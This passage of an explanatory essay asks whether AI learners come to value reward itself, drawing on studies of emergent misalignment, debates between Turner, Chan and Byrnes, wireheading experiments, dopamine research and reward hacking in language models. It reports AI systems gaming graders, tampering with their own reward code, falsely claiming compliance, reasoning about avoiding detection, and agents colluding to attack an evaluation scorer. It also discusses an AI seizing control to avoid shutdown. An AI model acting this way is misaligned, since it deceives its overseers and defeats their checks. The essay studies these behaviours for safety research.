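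This is good evidence for availability, because training appears to have selected a concept the model had already learned in pretraining. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured the persona's strength in several models beforehand and used it to predict how misaligned each would become, as Cruz and colleagues did with their features.

More than one persona was also involved. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to strengthen a feature for understatement. When 5 per cent of the training data was incorrect, the toxic persona was already more active, although tests found no misalignment. Broad misalignment appeared at 25 per cent incorrect data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

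### Why the general lesson is easier

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues asked why models trained on bad advice about one subject don't just learn to give bad advice about that subject. They trained models on bad medical advice and penalized changes to the models' answers on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad advice only about medicine, which shows that models can learn the narrow behavior, although ordinary training doesn't produce it.

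They compared the two solutions in two ways. Let v be the change that training makes to the model, and L(v) its loss on the medical data afterwards:

- **Efficiency** is how low L(v) gets for a given size of change, ‖v‖.
- **Stability** is how little the loss rises, L(v + ε) − L(v), when random noise ε disturbs the change.

The general solution was both more efficient and more stable. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

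Efficiency is closely related to availability, because a small change is enough to make a strongly represented disposition affect the model's answers. A preference for simplicity would also favor the general lesson over the narrow one, because the narrow lesson combines "harmful" with "only if the question is about medicine".

Changing the learning rate schedule doesn't seem to help a model learn only the narrow lesson. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 schedules on one model and one subject. None improved behaviour outside that subject while keeping training loss similar or lower.

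The amount of room for change may matter more. A common way to fine-tune a model cheaply, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while the addition contains 10,000 at rank 1 and 640,000 at rank 64. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5, a family of open models, broad misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose, from 15.8 per cent of coherent prose answers at rank 1 to 3.1 per cent at rank 64. At higher ranks, behaviour was closer to that of a model with all its parameters trained, which learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

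Of the language-model results, this one supports simplicity most clearly. The model learned the general lesson when the change had to be simple, but not when there was room for a more complicated one. Simplicity doesn't explain why, in the same study, the effect was strong in the 32-billion-parameter model but almost absent in the smaller ones, including one with 14 billion. The paper suggests that the smaller models lacked the relevant directions or didn't use them, which would be a difference in availability. The size threshold isn't general, because Edward Turner and colleagues had produced 40 per cent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters.

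### How far the lesson spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to describing all this as a change of persona. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and recorded the original model's activity, h, for each. They then measured the distance from the average activity for the training questions, h̄:

distance = 1 − cos(h, h̄)

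After training, the models' answers were more harmful when the questions were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training. The neural tangent kernel would predict this pattern.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result for each model. In three of their four data sets, questions near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer.

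When the original models were only instructed to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to harmfulness. The paper concludes that training doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. But a disposition can depend on context and still be learned from a persona in the pretraining data. The maze agent's attraction to cheese also weakened with distance.

Other results from the same study are harder to reconcile with a single concept of harm. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The code versions produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment were similar when training on medical advice was compared with training on financial advice (cosine 0.77), but unrelated when it was compared with training on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's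 own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing that direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's misaligned answers to 15.3 per cent. Neither the availability nor the simplicity of "harm" explains these differences, unless harm in advice and harm in code are separate concepts for the model.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting the effect is. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but largely because of a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and realign them. The study found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

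Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions and scored the models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, scores for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on average. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the models' earlier answers predicted some of them. If these models learned a value at all, it is much less steady than the baby's liking for juice.

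## Reward as a thing to be valued

In the experiments above, the rewards fit either of two concepts, coins or walls in some cases and colours or shapes in others. The concept of reward itself fits the rewards in all of them. If learners easily come to value reward, developers who reward an AI for collecting coins may get an AI that values high scores and collects coins only as long as doing so raises its score.

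### Four things called reward

Researchers use "reward" for at least four things. The signal is the number or brain activity that drives the learner's updates. A trace is anything the learner can observe that comes with the signal, such as a score on a screen or a pleasant feeling. The reward concept is the learner's own representation of being rewarded or graded. The cause is the event that triggers the signal.

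| | Baby with juice | Agent in CoinRun | Language model rewarded for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Activity in a reward circuit | The number 10 | A number from the grader |
| Trace | A pleasant taste | None | Test results it can read |
| Reward concept | "This will feel good", once she can think it | None at the start | What it has read about tests and graders |
| Cause | Sugar on the tongue | Touching the coin | Code that passes the tests |

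In the policy-gradient rule, the reward r multiplies each weight change, but the activities φ depend only on what the learner perceives. A network can therefore go through millions of rewarded steps without ever receiving a reward as an observation. De Font Reaulx separates two demands, and they apply to different rows of the table. Only the signal has to drive updates, while the learner could be trying to achieve anything in the other rows.

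Turner's pizza test depends only on an agent's choices, so an agent could pass it without representing reward. Byrnes thinks a person can want reward only after credit assignment has given value to her concept of reward, which in his view includes the concept of feeling good.

Wireheading means getting the signal or the trace directly, without its usual cause. The name comes from experiments that put a wire into a rat's brain. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the then-common view that reinforcement learning gives a generally intelligent agent an incentive to shortcut its reward sensor.

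Whether an agent would tamper with its reward signal depends on how it judges plans. Suppose a cleaning robot has a counter that goes up by one for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and it considers rewiring the counter to read 1,000. A robot that ranks plans by the counter's future reading would give this plan a score of 1,000, while one that ranks plans by how much rubbish it expects them to put in the bin would give it zero. The 2016 paper proposes building something like the second robot, which would use the reward signal only as evidence about which outcomes are good.

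### Turner's case against

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that ordinary training tends to produce the second kind of robot anyway. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's decisions depend on recognizing and picking up rubbish, so those habits grow stronger. Later it learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it should, since none of its rewarded decisions were aimed at the button. Like the adult who loves juice and refuses the wire, it could also foresee that pressing the button would lead to less rubbish being put away.

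One objection is that the AI might have thought about reward from the start, and training would then strengthen those thoughts. Turner answers that an AI working in a blue room could equally well think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", which nobody expects. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because further training in rooms with other wall colours would separate blue walls from reward, and no training could do the same for reward itself.

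Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their goal. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the one red object in a maze, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm such as value iteration will find the behaviour with the highest total reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

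A critic objected that a chess program optimizes reward when it searches through possible moves and picks the most rewarding sequence. Turner agreed, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

Another dispute concerns agents that both plan and learn. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and so get fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. A commenter replied that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward of 100, and that existing planning agents would go for the blueberry. Another participant defended Turner, arguing that such an agent still judges its predictions by the values it has already learned.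 If so, the outcome depends on whether the planner uses predicted reward or its learned values to choose, as it did with the cleaning robot.

### The case for an easy concept

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, made the main opposing argument in December 2022. As developers train an AI on more kinds of task, fewer concepts match the reward in all of them, so training should increasingly favour agents that represent reward and pursue it directly. The concept of rubbish, for example, matches the rewards for cleaning but not those for solving mazes. Turner had already accepted part of this argument, writing that training on mazes and training on sonnets might both strengthen thinking about reward, whereas only training on a given task strengthens the habits specific to it.

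The policy-gradient rule shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose training covers N kinds of task equally often. Each task has its own concept with an activity of 1, and "what gets a high score" has an activity of a in every task. Early in training, each rewarded choice adds about the same amount of weight per unit of activity. A task's own concept gains weight in only one task out of N, so its influence grows in proportion to 1/N. The score concept gains weight everywhere, and its influence grows in proportion to a². The two are equal when

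a = 1/√N

With a single task, the score concept has to be as active as its rival. With 100 tasks, it has to be only a tenth as active, and with 10,000 tasks, only a hundredth.

But other general concepts have the same advantage. "Do what the instructions ask" also fits nearly every task, and it differs from "get a high score" only where the grader makes a mistake. Such mistakes matter mainly late in training, like the glass fakes in the diamond example, so Chan's argument is strongest when training is long and the learner can fool the grader.

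Byrnes objected that developers don't want an AI that games its rewards, and will change the training when they see one doing so. Chan replied that developers would need a second measure to judge the AI, so they would end up selecting for a high score on both the reward and that measure. Byrnes also doubts that training in a complicated world ever selects the AI that would get the most reward. He has never tried cocaine because he knows he might become addicted, and he suggests that developers could similarly raise an AI in a "wirehead-proof crib" until it can foresee what wireheading would do to it.

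Byrnes nevertheless expects some desire for reward. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, where it would do anything for reward. Nearly all people have a weak drive, since they like to feel good, but they care about other things too. He considers a strong drive easy to avoid, because credit assignment only has to give value to something else once. But an agent could meet this condition and still want reward far more than anything else. He thinks a weak drive is hard to prevent altogether.

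He and Turner hold fairly similar views on this point. Turner expects intelligent agents to develop secondary, weaker values around reward. He suspects most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

In *Self-dialogue*, a forum essay, an optimist and a pessimist argue about AI with a brain-like design. The pessimist expects such an AI to end up either wanting reward itself or wanting to force people to give it reward. Byrnes also warns against picturing a wireheading AI as a harmless addict. An AI that planned to wirehead would realize that people might switch it off and repair the fault, so it would have a reason to take control of its surroundings first.

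### When the concept arrives

Turner's argument works best when the learner gets its first rewards before it has a concept of reward. A baby gets her first juice long before she can think about feeling good. By the time she can, her concept of juice already predicts the reward well, so the newer concept acquires little value, an effect called blocking. An agent trained from scratch on CoinRun also starts without a reward concept, and it may never form one, since nothing it observes would require it.

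A learner can also have the concept of reward without valuing it. Byrnes has read that cocaine would give him very intense feelings, but he is almost indifferent to taking it. In his account, credit assignment responds strongly to experience and hardly at all to secondhand information. A learner that finds a direct source of reward by accident, before it has other values to protect, is in much more danger of coming to value that source. Turner therefore advises developers to keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict the effect of pressing it.

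Language models, by contrast, have read about exams, test suites, benchmarks and AI training before they receive their first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining changes what a learner can compute at the start in ways he hadn't yet tried to analyse. The third premise suggests that the result depends on how active the concept of a grader is while the model works. A request for a soup recipe may hardly activate it. A programming task with visible tests should activate it much more, and a model that reasons in writing can activate it further by mentioning the tests.

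Hiding the reward from an AI helps only up to a point. A commenter on Byrnes's work suggested that developers could leave reward out of an AI's inputs, but acknowledged that this would stop working once the AI could inspect the system it runs on. A language model never receives its grader's score, but it can often work out from the task what the grader will check.

### Wires in the brain

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on a brief current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain places, some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one short period a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current until they starved.

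These rats got a reward signal without a cause such as food, and they pursued its source until they died. But a rat doesn't need a concept of reward to do this, because it can see the lever, and credit assignment can attach value to pressing it, just as it attached value to reaching for a pouch of juice. The experiments show how quickly a direct signal can overwhelm other motives once an animal has experienced it, but not that the animal would have looked for one before then.

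People can understand what the wire does and still keep using it. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. She eventually stimulated herself for much of the day and neglected her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. She still cared enough about other things to ask for help, but that didn't stop her from using the device when she had it.

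### What dopamine does

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, while monkeys learned that a signal such as a light came before a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the signal appeared and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their activity dropped when the juice was due.

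In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern with an error term from reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is again the expected total of future rewards. In this example, γ is 1 and a drop of juice is a reward of 1. Before training, every V is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises V from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 1. The error when the juice arrives is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

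If this is right, dopamine carries an update signal that depends on surprise, and a person who tried to maximize it would have to keep being surprised. Dopamine also differs from pleasure. In the 1980s and 1990s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. The rats no longer ate on their own initiative, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking. The rats that pressed levers for electric current may therefore have wanted it without enjoying it much.

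Later experiments supported parts of the 1997 account and complicated others. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure with rats and artificially activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored, so the dopamine signal seems to cause learning. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues observed that the dopamine response in mice gradually shifted from the time of the reward back to the time of the cue, as the equation predicts. But that year Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported several tests in which dopamine in mice didn't follow the equation. They proposed that dopamine helps the brain look back from a reward to find its cause.

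One of the revisions concerns what animals come to value. In a 2011 study, Shelly Flagel and colleagues trained rats with a lever that slid out just before food arrived elsewhere in the cage. Some rats went to the food tray, while others approached the lever and gnawed it, although this gained them nothing. The dopamine response moved from the food to the lever only in the second group. The same reward made the lever attractive in itself to some rats and only a sign of food to others, so knowing every reward the rats received wouldn't have been enough to predict what each would pursue.

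### Language models and their graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A model can do it out of habit or because it wants the score. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for evidence of the second motive. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering users to altering a checklist, and then gave it access to the code that set its own reward. It changed this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. A comparison model that had skipped the series never did so in 100,000 trials. Chan's argument predicts this kind of spread from task to task, though here it was rare.

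Training a model on documents about reward hacking can change its behaviour before it receives any reward. In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic continued a model's predictive training on invented documents. Some described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and others described it as the opposite. None demonstrated the behaviour. Models trained on the first kind flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tampered with a test. Standard further training removed the severe behaviour, but these models still reasoned slightly more about maximizing reward. Predictive training had given them both the concept and some inclination to act on it, perhaps because they were imitating the Claude they had read about.

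In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on real training tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat and became harmful in other ways, much like the models with emergent misalignment. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider harm disappeared. The rewards seem to have strengthened whatever the model took itself to be doing, such as breaking the rules or playing along with a permitted game. If they had only strengthened "get a high score", telling the model that cheating was acceptable should have made little difference.

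Since then, researchers have looked for reward inside the models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small sets of "value neurons", which encode a prediction of how well the model will do, and "dopamine neurons", which encode the error in that prediction. The positions of the value neurons carried over between data sets and models. These neurons are useful for estimating confidence, and a student can have a good sense of whether an answer is right without caring about the mark. This suggests that the neurons correspond more closely to V in the equation above than to a desire for reward.

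*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained simple classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to detect reward hacking while a model was still writing. Signs of it often appeared in the model's internal activity before its output. Asking the model to reason step by step could strengthen these signs when cheating could earn the reward. The experiments used a single benchmark, and detecting cheating doesn't show what the cheating is for.

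A newer method comes closer to answering that. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe a language model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, cheated on a training task, the descriptions included thoughts about how to avoid detection. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes another case, in which the same model broke a rule about which tools it could use and added a note falsely claiming that it had complied. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions referred to possible checkers.

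If these descriptions are accurate, the model represented a grader when it chose what to do, so a reward could attach value to that concept. But the descriptions come from a language model and could contain details that are plausible but false. They would be stronger evidence if changing the activity they describe also changed the model's choice.

### The scorer that agents misunderstood

The largest body of evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and 700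 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

The agents had already found a way to get correct answers without solving the tasks. If they had cared only about submitting correct answers, they could have stopped there. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. That they changed their plans to suit this belief is good evidence that a concept of the scorer was guiding them, since a habit shaped by past rewards doesn't depend on what an agent has just read about a particular scorer.

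This behavior is weaker evidence that each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer reacted, and others risked failing their tasks to help with the shared effort. An agent that valued only its own reward would have left this to other agents. The agents may have valued the group's success, or "beating the evaluation" as a project. Evaluations also don't normally update a model, so there may have been no reward signal to obtain. Most of the activity came from one internal model that the investigators call highly persistent, so it is risky to generalize to other models.

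### Telling a value from a habit

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal acts to get an outcome or out of habit. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar repulsive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. He then let the rats press again without giving them any sugar. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less than before, so they must have been pressing to get sugar. Rats that had earned 500 went on pressing as if nothing had changed. It is therefore risky to infer a value from persistence, since the rats that kept pressing cared less about what the lever produced. Researchers have had trouble producing this shift to habit in people through longer training.

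A similar test for an AI would change what earns reward and let the AI find out without training it further. Three kinds of learner that behave identically in training should then come apart:

| New situation | Values its score | Values the finished task | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now prefers something else | Changes at once | Keeps doing the task | Carries on as before |
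| It learns that nobody will grade the work | Makes less effort | Does the task | Carries on as before |
| It finds an unfamiliar way to get a score without doing the task | Uses it | Leaves it alone | Doesn't respond to it |

The test is easy to spoil with language models. If a researcher tells a model that the grader prefers short answers, it may comply because it treats this as an instruction. The information should therefore appear in a file the model reads for another purpose, and it should conflict with what the user asked for. A model that infers it is in an experiment may also do what it predicts the experimenters would like, which is itself a way of trying to please a grader.

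Researchers could avoid some of these problems by changing the model's internal activity directly, as Mini and colleagues did when they altered the maze agent's representation of where the cheese was. They would find the features that represent a grader, suppress them, and see whether the model still cheats. They would also need to repeat the test on a copy saved before reward training. If that copy already cheats in the same way, the model may have learned to imitate reward-seekers from its pretraining text, and the rewards may have added nothing.
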